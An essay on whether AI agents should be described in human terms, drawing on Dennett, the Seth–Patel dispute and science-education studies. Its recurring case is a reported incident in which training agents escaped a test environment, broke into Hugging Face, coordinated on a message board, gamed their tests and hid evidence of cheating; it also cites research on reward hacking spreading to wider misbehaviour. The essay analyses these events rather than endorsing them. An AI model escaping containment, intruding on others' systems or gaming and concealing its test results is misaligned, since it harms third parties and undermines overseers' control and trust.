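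The critics' own advice offers a better reply. Brookings recommends that legal texts name whoever determines a system's purpose, sets its thresholds and decides how to use its outputs. A writer can do this without pretending that a person selected every output. Bender and Inie allow a less agentive verb where a human subject does not fit, and the term "agentic tool" explicitly allows for some autonomy of action. A reporter can therefore use people as the subject when describing their choices, such as granting access or removing a check, and describe the unrequested step as something the system did.

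This reply drops part of the original rule, because it makes the system the subject again for the step that readers most want explained. It also doesn't settle which verb to use. "The model output a command" avoids human terms but doesn't show how that command related to the ones before it. "The agent tried to get around the safeguard" explains the relation, but "tried" is a verb people normally use for someone with an aim.

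## The case that human terms describe AI agents best

People who defend human terms for AI agents argue that words such as "try", "want" and "plan" help readers predict what an agent will do, and that readers know less about AI when writers avoid these words. Their argument begins with how agents differ from simpler machines. A driver who says that a car "tried" to start doesn't expect it to look for another way to start, but an AI agent that can't open a file may well search for a copy.

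### Three ways to predict what an agent will do

The defence draws on the American philosopher Daniel Dennett, who described three strategies for predicting behaviour, which he called the physical, design and intentional stances. Someone who takes the physical stance works from a thing's materials and the laws of physics. Someone who takes the design stance ignores the materials and assumes the thing will work as its makers intended, as people do when they set an alarm clock without knowing what is inside. Someone who takes the intentional stance treats the thing as a rational agent. They work out what it ought to believe, given the information it has, and what it ought to want, given its purpose. They then predict that it will do whatever would satisfy those wants if those beliefs were true.

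Suppose an online shop uses an AI agent to find out why its website shows the wrong delivery dates and fix the problem. The agent can read and edit the website's code and run its tests.

A physicist who knew the state of every transistor in the data centre could in principle calculate the agent's next command, but nobody can do this in practice, and the result would be a list of voltages.

The design stance is more useful. An engineer knows how the loop of commands and results works, and that it stops within two hours. The engineer can also predict that the agent won't email customers, because nobody connected it to an email program. But the engineer can't predict from this which of the website's thousands of files the agent will open next.

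The agent's next step is easy to guess from the intentional stance. Its goal is to correct the dates, and a test has just failed with an error message about time zones. Someone with no training in computing can predict that the agent will look at the code that handles time zones, change something and run the test again. They can also predict that if the error message is wrong, the agent will "fix" the time zones and leave the real fault alone.

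The intentional stance also produces bad predictions. A person who thinks of the agent as a colleague will expect it to remember on Tuesday what it found on Monday, but a new run starts without Monday's record unless someone supplies it. The engineer knows how the loop works and predicts this correctly.

Dennett didn't think that every successful prediction justified talk of beliefs. We can predict that a lectern will stay put by saying that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, but we could already predict this without the beliefs and wants, so they add nothing. He also didn't think that the intentional stance excused machines that pass for human. In 2023 he attacked companies for making "counterfeit people", which is an objection to anthropomorphic design.

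### From prediction to public understanding

The software engineer Sean Goedecke (2026), in *Why we should anthropomorphize AI agents*, applies Dennett's idea to AI agents. He compares them with Stockfish, a chess program. "Stockfish is trying to protect its king" explains a move better than "Stockfish is multiplying floating-point numbers", though both are true. People also say that Amazon "wants" something when no individual employee does, and that Hamlet wants justice though Hamlet is only words on a page. People who talk this way aren't claiming that a company, a program or a fictional character is conscious.

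Most readers can't use a physical description of an agent and know little about its design. Words for goals and plans let them predict that an agent will look for another way to do a task when someone blocks its first attempt. If a writer removes those words and offers nothing that supports the same prediction, readers will underestimate what the agent will do, even if every sentence they read is accurate.

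The argument has two weak points. It assumes that no usable alternative to human terms predicts an agent's behaviour as well, but a careful writer may be able to find one. It also assumes that readers take "wants" to describe behaviour rather than feelings.

The second point matters because a great deal can depend on the definition. Cheung, in *Anthropomorphize AI, but first learn what ‘AI wants’ means*, describes how the mathematician Timothy Gowers breaks down the risk that AI will cause human extinction:

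P(doom) = P(W) × P(K | W) × P(A | K, W)

W stands for AI systems having wants at all, K for their wanting human extinction, and A for their having the power to cause it. The vertical bar means "given that". Gowers puts P(W) at close to 100 percent, because by a want he means only "outward behaviour that it is reasonable to think of as fulfilling aims". A reader who took "want" to mean a felt desire might put P(W) at 1 percent. If that reader accepted the other two numbers, the final estimate would be about a hundred times smaller, even though the two agreed completely about how the systems behave. Under Gowers's definition, people can check the statement "AI wants" by watching what a system does. The definition doesn't by itself make the risk high, because all the difficulty of the estimate lies in the other two factors.

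### The break-in at Hugging Face

The argument became a public quarrel after an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI was evaluating two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one. Perrigo (2026), in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*, reported that the models left an isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a model-hosting company. OpenAI's employees had not directed this and didn't know about it for several days. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, believed that OpenAI had "no malicious intent". He found it "quite mind-blowing that all of this happened autonomously", according to Alspach (2026), in *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack*.

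The coverage used human terms from the start, as in the Associated Press headline *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (2026). In August, OpenAI published a 38-page technical report, and two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published a 91-page one. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel spent three days reading both, then offered to tell the whole story "in plain English". His essay, *The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations* (2026), appeared on 29 August and spread very widely.

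Patel's story starts in May, when OpenAI was training a model to work with other agents and to persist with tasks that seem impossible. Some of the tasks really were impossible, because OpenAI had accidentally left out something they required. The agents, which were separate runs of the same model, began leaving one another messages on a shared system and later found a way onto the internet. Both behaviours raised their scores, so the training reinforced them. In early July the volume of messages crashed the system. While repairing it, OpenAI wiped the messages without realising the agents had been communicating. Patel calls this the first "civilization".

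The second lasted from 7 to 12 July. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skill. The test's designers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of its tasks are impossible. Around 1,200 agents used a new message board and sent more than 70,000 messages. One message began "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board", and another described the agents as "a collective". Within hours, one agent had found a way to produce the correct answer to any task without solving it as the instructions required.

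OpenAI's grading software checked only the answer, so the agents could have submitted it and passed. But the instructions said that cheating would count as failure, and the agents acted as if the software would check for cheating. They worked to hide the evidence and make the answers look legitimate. This was the group that broke into Hugging Face. According to Patel, a third civilization later took over part of OpenAI.

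Patel tells all this as an epic, with the agent that posted the first message as Philip of Macedon and the one that took over and coordinated hundreds of others as Alexander the Great.

### Seth's objections and Patel's reply

Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex who studies consciousness, replied on X the next day. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *Dwarkesh Patels’s wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*, reprinted the core of Seth's post. Seth granted that the agents had done "unexpectedly bad things" and then took Patel's sentences one at a time:

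- Patel wrote that, to the agents, it "probably felt like they had spent a human-subjective-week" failing at their tasks. Seth answered that agents don't experience time, or anything else.
- Patel wrote that agents "became giddy with excitement", "discovered" something, "naturally assumed" something and "desperately wanted" something. Seth answered that agents are lines of code, which don't feel emotions, assume, think, want or figure things out.
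- Patel wrote that many agents of the second civilization "died trying". Seth called the word "civilization" hubris and said that agents can't die because they were never alive.
- Patel described an argument on Twitter about whether some agents had truly sacrificed themselves for the swarm or were doomed anyway. Seth answered "Neither", because agents do what their code tells them, "just as water finds its way down a slope".

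Seth thought the wording would do harm by distracting people from OpenAI's lax testing arrangements, leading them to misunderstand why the agents acted as they did, and encouraging calls for AI rights on the grounds that agents might suffer or die.

The first of these is the accountability argument, which Patel's text only partly supports. He writes that AI training is "kinda sloppy" and that OpenAI "seems to have gotten lazy" about its grading software, so he hardly hides the company's role. But readers may not remember those remarks as well as his reference to Alexander the Great.

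*Podcaster’s Viral Post About the Hugging Face Hack Sparks Debate* (Wright, 2026) quotes an addendum in which Patel answered his critics. He considered it "entirely natural and appropriate" for anyone who had read the agents' messages to use human terms. He would without hesitation call an alien species that behaved this way a civilization, especially if more than a thousand of its members had organised hierarchies to pursue shared goals. He saw no value in avoiding words for intention when describing behaviour that is "impossible to make sense of without these concepts".

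### Function, experience and life

Seth rejects all of Patel's disputed words together, and Patel defends them together. But the words make different kinds of claim, and different evidence bears on each:

| What the words imply | Patel's words | What would show whether they fit |
|---|---|---|
| Function | discovered, assumed, coordinated, figured out | the agents' messages and commands, and the record of their training |
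| Experience | felt, giddy, delighted, desperate | an accepted theory of consciousness that covers software |
| Life or society | died, civilization | definitions of life and society, and what happens when a run ends |

Some phrases straddle the rows. In "desperately wanted", the verb can describe function, as it does for Gowers, while the adverb adds a feeling.

Seth's objection is strongest against words for experience. Patel cites the agents' capitals and exclamation marks as evidence that they were giddy. A model trained on human writing will produce such messages when the context resembles an exciting discovery, whether or not it feels anything, so the messages can't show whether the agents felt giddy. Wright makes the same point about reporting, although he used "groupthink" and "altruism" in his own coverage of the incident.

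Seth goes further and says that the agents experience nothing. In *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, Seth (2026) had argued that consciousness is more likely to be a property of life than of computation. In an October interview, described by Troy (2026) in *The AI Consciousness Trap with Dr. Anil Seth*, he maintained that today's AI isn't conscious. Goedecke objects that Seth's arguments give reasons for doubt but don't justify calling AI sentience "vanishingly unlikely". The case against "giddy" doesn't depend on Seth's theory, though, because a reporter who can't tell whether the agents felt anything shouldn't report that they did.

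Words for life and society also mislead readers. *A New Form Of Life* (Haseltine, 2026) argues that AI is alive by any working definition drawn from biology. Even if that were right, a reader told only that an agent "died" would not expect the model's weights to remain after the run ends, or an engineer to be able to start another run and give it the saved record of the first.

"Civilization" suggests many separate individuals, and perhaps generations and institutions. The agents did divide their labour, which is the best point in Patel's favour. But they were runs of the same model, so when hundreds of them agreed, it was nothing like agreement among hundreds of people who had thought about a question independently. Calling them a "civilization" also helps us predict little that we couldn't predict by calling them "a large group of agents coordinating through a message board". By Dennett's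 own standard, that puts the term close to his example of a lectern, whose behaviour we predict no better by saying it has beliefs. Sriram Krishnan, a technology investor who became a White House adviser on AI, recommended Patel's post for its timeline but objected that the agents were not civilizations and had no more desires than a CPU thread (a sequence of instructions that a processor runs). *How AI's humans talk about human-like AI* (Hurley, 2026) collects this and other responses.

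Krishnan is right about civilizations, but the comparison with a thread is less convincing about desires, at least in Gowers's sense. When the agents met an obstacle, they tried one approach after another, whereas a thread stops or waits, as its programmer specified.

Seth's objections are weakest against words that describe function. Saying that an agent "discovered" the message board means that it lacked some information, obtained it and then acted on it, which readers can check against the agents' records. Those records could even count against Patel, since OpenAI's training had already rewarded earlier agents for communicating in much the same way, and "discovered" overstates what an agent does when it follows a trained habit.

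"Sacrifice" is the hardest word to judge. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has warned for decades that AI could destroy humanity, wrote that agents showed "self-sacrificing altruistic behavior". In a reply the day before Patel's essay appeared, Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, urged people in AI safety to stay scientifically, mathematically and philosophically rigorous, and to drop loaded words such as "self-sacrificing" and "suicide" for events such as an agent's shutdown.

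Seth's "Neither" is a fair response to "suicide," which implies both a life and a wish to end it. But part of the dispute about "sacrifice" is factual. Either some agents used up their attempts in a way that helped others while they could still have completed their own tasks, or only agents with impossible tasks did. Investigators could compare the two groups, and the answer would matter to anyone designing the next test. Seth dismisses this question along with the one about inner experience. Calling the event a "shutdown" doesn't settle it either, because the word covers both an agent stopped by an engineer and one that used up its own attempt for the group.

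### Did the agents only do what their code told them?

The program that runs a language model is fairly short and general. It multiplies and adds numbers in a fixed order, and engineers can change the model's behaviour by loading different weights, without changing the code. These agents' particular behaviour therefore came mostly from their weights, which training produced and nobody wrote. For example, they started a message board although nobody had written code directing them to do so.

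Seth may have meant "code" loosely, to include the weights. In that case the sentence is true, just as it is true that a person's brain obeys the laws of chemistry. But the system could still assume things or pursue goals in the functional sense, and the sentence doesn't help anyone predict what the system will do next. OpenAI had the program, the weights and the instructions, and still did not foresee what happened.

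In 1890 William James identified a related problem with the comparison with water. Iron filings moving towards a magnet will press against a card placed in the way and stay there, but Romeo will find a way round or over a wall that separates him from Juliet. The filings follow a fixed path, so whether they reach the magnet depends on accidents, while Romeo can keep changing his path to reach the same end. Water running downhill is like the filings. Whatever they did or did not feel, the agents were more like Romeo, because they looked for new routes when the intended one failed.

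Still, the behaviour may have been foreseeable even though nobody foresaw it. OpenAI had trained the model to persist and to collaborate, gave it some tasks that it could not do by permitted means, and rewarded it when forbidden means worked. Someone who knew all this could have expected trouble without using any mental terms. Christian Catalini, an economist whose posts Marcus and Wright both quote, traces the cause to competition between AI laboratories. He writes that "the model did not want to escape" and that the laboratories are in a race where anything that slows them down, including security, puts them at a disadvantage. That may well explain why the safeguards were weak, but not what the agents did once they got past them. Catalini also takes the intentional stance towards a company, since he predicts what OpenAI will do from its incentives.

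### Is the behaviour senseless without intentional words?

Patel's claim is the opposite of Seth's. The best test of it is the strangest part of the story, when the agents kept working for days after they had answers that would pass.

Jared Kubin, an investor whom Marcus also quotes, laughed at the word "civilizations" and described programs writing text to a shared drive. His description is accurate but leaves out what the text was for. An explanation based on rewards, that the agents did whatever led to high scores, is worse because it wrongly predicts that they would submit the answers and stop. Their behaviour makes sense once a reader knows that they assumed OpenAI would check for cheating and that they aimed to pass. They were acting on a false belief, and the intentional stance is most useful in such cases.

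Haldar, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, sides with Seth on style and would have preferred something closer to an air-crash investigation report. A writer could describe the behaviour in that style: "The agents' messages stated that the grading software would detect cheating. The software contained no such check. The agents then issued commands that would have removed signs of cheating from their records." A reader can follow this without the words "assumed", "wanted" or "desperate", so Patel exaggerates when he says that the behaviour can't be understood without the language of intention.

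But the plain version works because it still includes what the agents took to be true and the result their commands would have had, and readers can infer the aim from these. Without the first sentence, the commands become baffling again. Crash investigators leave out how giddy anyone was, but they routinely report what the pilots believed about their altitude and what they decided to do about it, because the flight path alone doesn't explain an accident.

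Statements about aims can also be wrong, and part of their value is that they can then be corrected. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, an early account of the incident, reported that the models had broken into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test. In Patel's later account, the agents could produce the answers within hours of setting up the message board, and only had to make them look honest. Cheung notes that early reports got the motive wrong, a correction that a reporter who refused to discuss aims could not have made. The two versions suggest different precautions, since locking up the answers would help against the first motive but do little about the second.

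The agents' messages are imperfect evidence of those aims, because researchers have found that a model's written reasoning sometimes leaves out things that affected its answer. A stated aim is more credible when the agent's later commands fit it, as they did here.

Goedecke makes the bolder claim that thinking of AI as human-like predicted the incident. He lists the agents' division into planners and executors, their work on tasks that brought them no immediate benefit, and some agents' refusal to cooperate. He argues that someone who thinks of AI as a mere program has to invent a new explanation for each. The list would be stronger evidence if someone had written it down before the incident. His earliest example of a prediction is a 2009 essay about whether perfectly rational people would fight for one another in a war. A fair test would show people the first half of an agent's record, described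 in either intentional or technical terms, and compare how well each group predicts the second half.

### The danger of too little anthropomorphism

Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, thinks that anthropomorphizing AI too little can also mislead people. On 1 September he replied to a post by Matthew Kenney, who had written that human terms shift blame from the company to "some abstract entity". Shevlin argued that models do act in many humanlike ways, so there are "parallel dangers of *insufficient* anthropomorphism". He said people who think of these systems only as tools will imagine them as "far more inert, passive, and dumb than they really are". He also recognizes the opposite risk. In *My research*, he lists "Apply Rich Psychological Terms in AI with Care", a 2019 paper he wrote with Marta Halina.

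The crash in early July shows how the danger Shevlin describes could arise. Engineers who think of agents as inert would treat a flood of traffic that brings down a shared system as a fault to repair, and OpenAI did repair it. An engineer who asked what the agents were using the system for might have found the messages. Patel doesn't explain why OpenAI missed them, so we can't tell whether this view of agents was the reason.

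Research on animals offers a precedent. For much of the twentieth century, behaviourist psychologists refused to discuss what animals think or feel. Asterisk's *Are We Smart Enough to Know How Smart AIs Are* describes how scientists came to regard this ban as too restrictive, or simply wrong. The primatologist Frans de Waal, for example, argued that the best explanation of political manoeuvring among apes is that they can model one another's beliefs and intentions. The parallel is imperfect because apes and humans share ancestors and have similar brains, which makes similar minds likely. A language model resembles people because its developers trained it on human writing, so its output is likely to sound human whatever process produces it.

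People who work for the same company disagree on the question. Shevlin and Kasirzadeh, for example, both work for Google DeepMind. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, says that the temptation to use human terms is understandable but that the technology is a tool. An OpenAI researcher who posts as "roon" argues that picturing "guys living in computers" prepares people better for the future than avoiding anthropomorphism at all costs.

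That picture would also mislead people. Cheung separates weak anthropomorphism, which uses AI's likeness to people to predict its behaviour, from strong anthropomorphism, which treats AI as human in every respect. Someone who took the strong view would conclude that the agents wouldn't go to such lengths over a test, because no sane person would.

### Characters and the models that play them

On 1 October *The New York Times* published *These Things Are Computers. Stop Talking About Them Like They’re Human*, an essay by Leif Weatherby (2026), who directs the Digital Theory Lab at New York University. Weatherby accepts some anthropomorphism. He says his dog loves him, and he addresses a chatbot as "you" without thinking it is alive. He objects to a way of thinking that he traces to AI research itself. Researchers at Anthropic had compared their models with Edmund in *King Lear*, who hears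 himself called base and decides to act that way. They believed that a model which learns to cheat at one thing takes on the identity of a wrongdoer and misbehaves more widely. Weatherby asks why experts talk about computer programs "as if they had souls", and he blames such language for much of the current panic about AI and for bad policy proposals.

If the comparison with Edmund is right, and the model's wider misbehaviour comes from what cheating implies about its character, then permission to cheat should prevent that misbehaviour. Anthropic's researchers tested this in 2025. When they told a model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting, it went on cheating, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared. Weatherby could accept this result without believing that the model has a soul. According to the newsletter Robots for the Rest of Us, the thesis of his book *Language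 Machines* is that language requires neither a mind nor intentions. In human writing, people who cheat when they know it is wrong tend to do other bad things, while people who bend the rules of a game with permission do not. A model that has learned those patterns could reproduce them without having a mind.

Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist at Imperial College London, worked out a position between the two with Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds in *Role play with large language models* (2023). They suggest thinking of a chatbot as playing a character. Words such as "believes" and "wants" then apply to the character, much as they apply to Hamlet, but not in their full human sense to the model that produces the character. People can use these words to predict what the system will output next.

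Shanahan and his co-authors deny that the model has a self to return to, as an actor does after a play. They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A person playing it thinks of an object and then answers questions about it. A chatbot may say it has thought of an object without having settled on one. If the user regenerates the final answer several times, the chatbot may name a different object each time, and every one will fit its earlier answers. The text so far narrows the range of characters and continuations open to the model at each point.

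This account fits the messages that Patel found striking. When a lone agent stuck on a hopeless task finds others in the same position, the model continues the text as a character in such a story might, writing in capital letters and talking of a collective. A reporter can call the messages excited, as one might call a letter in a novel excited, without claiming that the agent itself is excited.

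Describing an agent's behavior as role play is no reason to think the agent is safe. Shanahan and his co-authors warned that a system playing a character determined to survive could do real harm if it had access to email or other tools. Agents did break into Hugging Face, whether they wanted to get in or were playing characters who did.

Role play explains the agents' tone better than their persistence. The 2023 paper was mainly about chatbots that had learned from human text, and the characters in such text usually give up at some point. OpenAI had since rewarded this model for success, which trained it to keep going when a task looked impossible. A reader who thought only about which character the model was playing would have had little reason to expect the agents to keep looking for a way to cheat.

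## The case for human terms as a way to reach non-technical people

Some people describe AI in human terms to reach readers who would otherwise learn nothing about the subject, without claiming that the terms are accurate. A legislator with a dozen bills to read won't open a 91-page technical report, and neither will most voters, school pupils or patients whose hospital uses AI to read scans. A story about characters who want something is easier to follow and remember, and readers who follow it can ask better questions. Patel's retelling of the Hugging Face break-in as an epic shows how far such a story can spread.

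The argument depends on human terms holding people's attention and helping them learn without leaving false beliefs that are hard to correct. Science teachers have argued about this for decades, because they too describe mindless things as if they had minds.

### The older dispute in science teaching

Many biology educators object to sentences such as "the chameleon changes colour because it wishes to hide", which gives the animal a human wish and explains the change by its purpose (teleology). Zohar and Ginossar (1998), in *Lifting the taboo regarding teleology and anthropomorphism in biology education*, argued that teachers should stop treating such sentences as forbidden. Children will meet them in popular films and books anyway, and philosophers and biologists have never agreed that explanations by purpose are always wrong.

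Zohar and Ginossar also had evidence that high-school students who accepted a human-like sentence did not necessarily reason in human-like terms themselves. In a separate field study, biology students who used a textbook full of such sentences were no more likely afterwards to produce similar explanations of their own. Students also reported that the wording had helped them learn.

The point about films and books applies just as well to AI, since people will go on reading that chatbots "want" things whatever a stylebook recommends. The findings about students are harder to apply to people reading the news, who, unlike biology students, usually have no teacher to correct a wrong idea.

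Teachers of younger children are more doubtful. Kallery and Psillos (2004), in *Anthropomorphism and Animism in Early Years Science*, gave written tasks and group interviews to ten Greek teachers of children aged four to six. Seven would use human terms with caution, two would avoid them and one would use them freely, but all ten admitted using them in class. To explain earthquakes, for example, they drew the earth as a woman with an angry face who shakes us.

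Some of these teachers wanted to hold the attention of children who lost interest in scientific explanations. But most said they usually chose human terms because they didn't know the subject well enough, and one used them "to cover up my ignorance". They worried that the stories confused or frightened children. Some children had asked why the teacher put it that way "when it is not like that".

The teachers also had trouble noticing their own wording. After studying definitions and examples, they each described a lesson that deliberately used human terms and tried to underline every instance, but seven of the ten found only a small proportion. Ten teachers are too few to represent a profession, but a reporter who writes that an agent "went rogue" could likewise be unaware of the metaphor or unable to explain what happened.

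One way to tell whether someone is simplifying a subject or doesn't understand it is to ask them to explain it to an expert as well. *Intentional water and tired wood*, a 2024 study of why primary teachers use human-like explanations, used this test. Most participants gave such explanations only to pupils, so they were probably simplifying, but a substantial minority more likely lacked the knowledge. An editor could apply the same test to a story about AI by asking the reporter for a version that an engineer would accept.

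### What experiments found

Human terms can change what people believe about minds without affecting how well they learn facts. *Do cavies talk?* (Ganea, Canfield and colleagues, 2014) tested 70 children aged three to five with realistically illustrated picture books about three unfamiliar animals. Half the children heard factual text, and the others heard text that gave the animals human traits, such as a mother cavy (a kind of rodent) telling her babies not to be afraid. A second researcher then showed each child a photograph of the real animal and asked questions about it. Both groups learned the facts about equally well, but children who had heard the human-like version more often said that real animals talk or feel human emotions.

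A second experiment used drawings of animals behaving like people. It also included five-year-olds who had seen no book. The table shows how often five-year-olds in the two experiments correctly declined to give the animals human traits:

| Book | Human traits rejected |
|---|---|
| Realistic pictures, factual words | 63% |
| Realistic pictures, human-like words | 40% |
| Human-like pictures, factual words | 56% |
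| Human-like pictures and words | 29% |
| No book | 50% |

The words seem to have mattered more than the pictures, but in this five-way comparison only the difference between the fully realistic book and the fully human-like one was statistically significant. It is also unclear how much the human-like words added false beliefs and how much the factual words removed them. Combining human-like words and pictures also reduced factual learning. Three-year-olds answered 75 percent of the factual questions correctly after the combined version, compared with 90 percent when only the pictures were human-like.

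In *Learning about real animals from anthropomorphic media*, Geerdts, Van de Walle and LoBue (2016) found no such harm when they read books about camouflage to 48 preschool children. Human-like words and pictures did not interfere with learning or give children unrealistic beliefs about animals' minds, and the pictures may have helped. But only about a dozen children heard each of the four versions, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect in either direction.

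In a larger test after the COVID-19 pandemic, Menendez, Richardson and colleagues (2024, *Discovering the World of Viruses*) randomly assigned children aged five to eight to one of three picture books, which they read at home with a parent. One explained realistically how the virus spreads and how the body destroys it. Another gave the same explanation, but its virus had a face and limbs, "wanted" to make people sick and "hoped" to enter others. The control book showed a child falling ill and recovering but never mentioned viruses. About a month later, 220 children took a test scored out of 26. The average was 16.7 for each virus book and 13.5 for the control. Children given the human-like book were no more likely than those given the realistic one to think that viruses feel pain or try to make people ill.

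Adults may be similarly resistant. McGellin, Grand and Sullivan (2021), in *Stop avoiding the inevitable*, gave 174 adults science writing with or without human terms. They found no difference in understanding or in how often readers thought in human-like terms. Those who read the human-like text tended to give more vivid examples and make fewer generalisations, so the wording may be both memorable and slightly distracting.

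### Do human terms hold attention?

The evidence for this part of the argument is weaker than the argument's popularity suggests. McGellin and colleagues found that adults enjoyed the two kinds of text equally. Menendez and colleagues predicted that families would read the human-like virus book more often and enjoy it more than the realistic one, but families did neither. Average enjoyment was 3.63 out of 5 for the human-like book and 3.72 for the realistic one. Eisen, Taggart and Lillard (2022) state their result in the title of their paper, *Children Prefer Familiar Fantasy, but not Anthropomorphism, in Their Storybooks*.

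Menendez and colleagues cite two meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of many experiments) that found human features benefit both learning and motivation. The meta-analyses mostly covered depictions, such as a face added to a diagram, so they are better evidence about illustrations of AI than about the verbs used to describe it.

Human terms may do more to create a sense of closeness. In *How (not) to increase older adults’ tendency to anthropomorphise in serious games*, older adults read a story about a non-human character. Those who read a version that emphasised its likeness to people identified with it more (4.86 on average, compared with 3.84) and credited it with more emotion and consciousness (5.36, compared with 3.29). For a writer on AI, the first effect is the benefit, but the same story also produced the second, which is the harm that critics predict.

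Campaigners care most about whether people act. Menendez and colleagues cite studies in which human-like descriptions led adults to see viruses as more dangerous and take more precautions. But in their own experiment, children who read the human-like book were less afraid, averaging 1.57 on a three-point scale compared with 1.86. The effect on fear probably depends on the kind of character the writer creates, since a cartoon germ and an invader that "attacks" the body are both human-like.

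A good story also doesn't have to turn the technology into a character. Patricia Ganea, who led the cavy experiments, worked on a study in which children aged four to six learned moral lessons better from human characters than from animals that behaved like people. According to the University of Toronto's *Choosing Dora over Franklin*, Ganea doubts the common belief that children find such animals captivating. An account of the Hugging Face break-in could follow the OpenAI engineers who repaired a crashed system without realising what had crashed it. They have motives, make mistakes and face consequences, without raising the question of whether they are conscious.

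### Why AI is a harder case

The virus experiment added human terms to a full explanation that a virologist had checked, whereas headlines about AI often use such terms in place of an explanation. The result therefore supports writing that an agent "wanted" to pass a test if the writer then explains how training rewarded it for passing, but gives little support to using "wanted" without that explanation.

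Readers are also more likely to take human terms literally when the subject is AI. When the virus study ended, the researchers told families that viruses have no faces and can't move by themselves. There is no equally short correction for AI, because a chatbot produces fluent sentences about its own feelings, and whether it "wants" anything depends on what the speaker means by the word. The children in Ganea and colleagues' first experiment had a similar difficulty. They rejected human behaviour such as talking 63 percent of the time, but human emotions only 36 percent of the time, perhaps because it is harder to see whether a handfish feels proud than whether it talks.

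A legislator may know less about AI agents than a preschool child knows about animals, so human terms could mislead adults even though they understand figures of speech better than children do. Freire and colleagues found few studies that directly varied how a text described AI, so the claim that human terms improve attention, recall or willingness to act on AI rests largely on research about other subjects. A direct test would describe the same incident to some people in human terms and to others in plain terms, then record whether they finished reading, what they remembered a week later and whether they contacted a representative. It should also record whether they thought an employee had ordered the incident, because the account informs people only if they remember it correctly.

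### Who uses human terms, and what they want

A teacher who says that a plant "loves" the sun normally wants the pupil to move on to a more accurate explanation. A company selling software has no such reason to correct the phrase "your AI colleague understands you", because it can keep customers who go on believing it. Some marketing advice even favours keeping AI "magical". The name of the field has a similar history. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, recounts how John McCarthy and three colleagues used "artificial intelligence" in a 1955 funding proposal for a summer workshop. McCarthy chose the name largely to distinguish the project from cybernetics, then the dominant approach.

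Campaigners and worried researchers want people to act before a danger arrives. In September 2026 the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned, warning that AI could "kill us all by the end of the decade". Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told senators that Congress had about a year to act. Some of the warnings come from companies building AI. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, has urged leaders not to allow a "handover" of society to AI.

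Critics call this "doom" messaging, and some suspect that it doubles as advertising, since a product that could end the world sounds powerful. Sinha objects that fear of "rogue synthetic minds" and utopian promises rely on the same broken metaphors and misdirect policy. He writes that safety concerns "completely hijacked" public discussion that month. A campaigner could take this as proof that the messaging at least got attention.

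Not everyone who heard the warnings agreed with them. President Donald Trump dismissed them and compared them to warnings about climate change, according to The New Indian Express's *Trump renames artificial intelligence as 'super intelligence', rejects international regulation of AI* (2026).

A warning about AI can also be frightening without human terms. "AI could kill us all" describes an outcome that requires no motive, as when a dam collapses and kills people. A campaigner warning about a system that pursues the wrong goal needs some word for a goal, but not "hatred" or "revenge". Conservationists face a related choice when deciding whether to present animals as human-like to win support. Root-Bernstein, Douglas and colleagues, in *Anthropomorphized species as tools for conservation*, treat this as a useful tool with good and bad effects.

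The journalist Taylor Lorenz argues that people who write about AI should state their goals. This would help readers, because the sentence "the model wants to survive" could come from a teacher simplifying a lesson, a company advertising its product or a campaigner asking for a new law. But a campaigner can be open about wanting a pause in AI development and still exaggerate.

### The "super intelligence" renaming

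Politicians use such language to sell a policy. On 22 September Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that US government documents would now call AI "super intelligence", because "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He also promised to encourage the technology rather than rein it in, Stan reported in *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN* (2026). Polls he ran on social media supported him, according to Tech Times UK's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence' Rebrand Creates A Bigger AI Problem* (2026).

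An executive order titled "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence" followed a week later. It left legal definitions unchanged for now (Dickey, *AI by any other name?*). In October the State Department extended the new term to emails, speeches, websites and official titles, but exempted legal language and historical records, according to *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026). *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reported that some agencies were still writing "AI" in early December, although Trump had called anyone who didn't use the new term "the enemy".

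Unlike Patel's essay, the new name doesn't tell a story about what a system wants, but it does place software near the top of a human scale of intelligence. It is also memorable, which counts in its favor under the argument from engagement. But "superintelligence" already meant a hypothetical intellect that surpasses human abilities. Terrill (2026), in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*, reported that some experts consider the government's use of the term more aspirational than accurate.

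The change makes it harder to explain the difference between the AI in use now and the superintelligence that Wang warns is coming soon. A voter who has read an official email about the "super intelligence" that a department already uses may conclude that superintelligence has arrived and turned out to be harmless. Another may assume that the department's software is smarter than any person. The term, which Trump calls "much more accurate", would misinform both. Trump added on 4 December that the technology "might be too super" at times and needed some care.

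### Metaphors that come with their limits

A writer can use a human comparison and then explain where it fails. Taber (2025), in *What is the point of explaining science*, describes how this works in teaching, where calling the nucleus the "brain" of a cell is only a starting point. In teaching, the feeling that something "makes sense" is important but not sufficient, and Taber asks whether the same should apply to science communication outside education. A newspaper article has to explain the comparison's limits itself, because its writer can't correct the comparison in the next lesson as a teacher can.

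The teachers in Kallery and Psillos's study also thought human terms would cause fewer problems if the teacher knew the science, the children already understood some of the topic, and everyone realised the words were figurative. A general reminder that "AI isn't human" does little to meet the last condition, because it doesn't tell readers which conclusion to avoid. For a companion chatbot, the writer should explain that affectionate messages are not evidence of affection. For an agent that deleted files, it may be more useful to say that no programmer chose the deletion.

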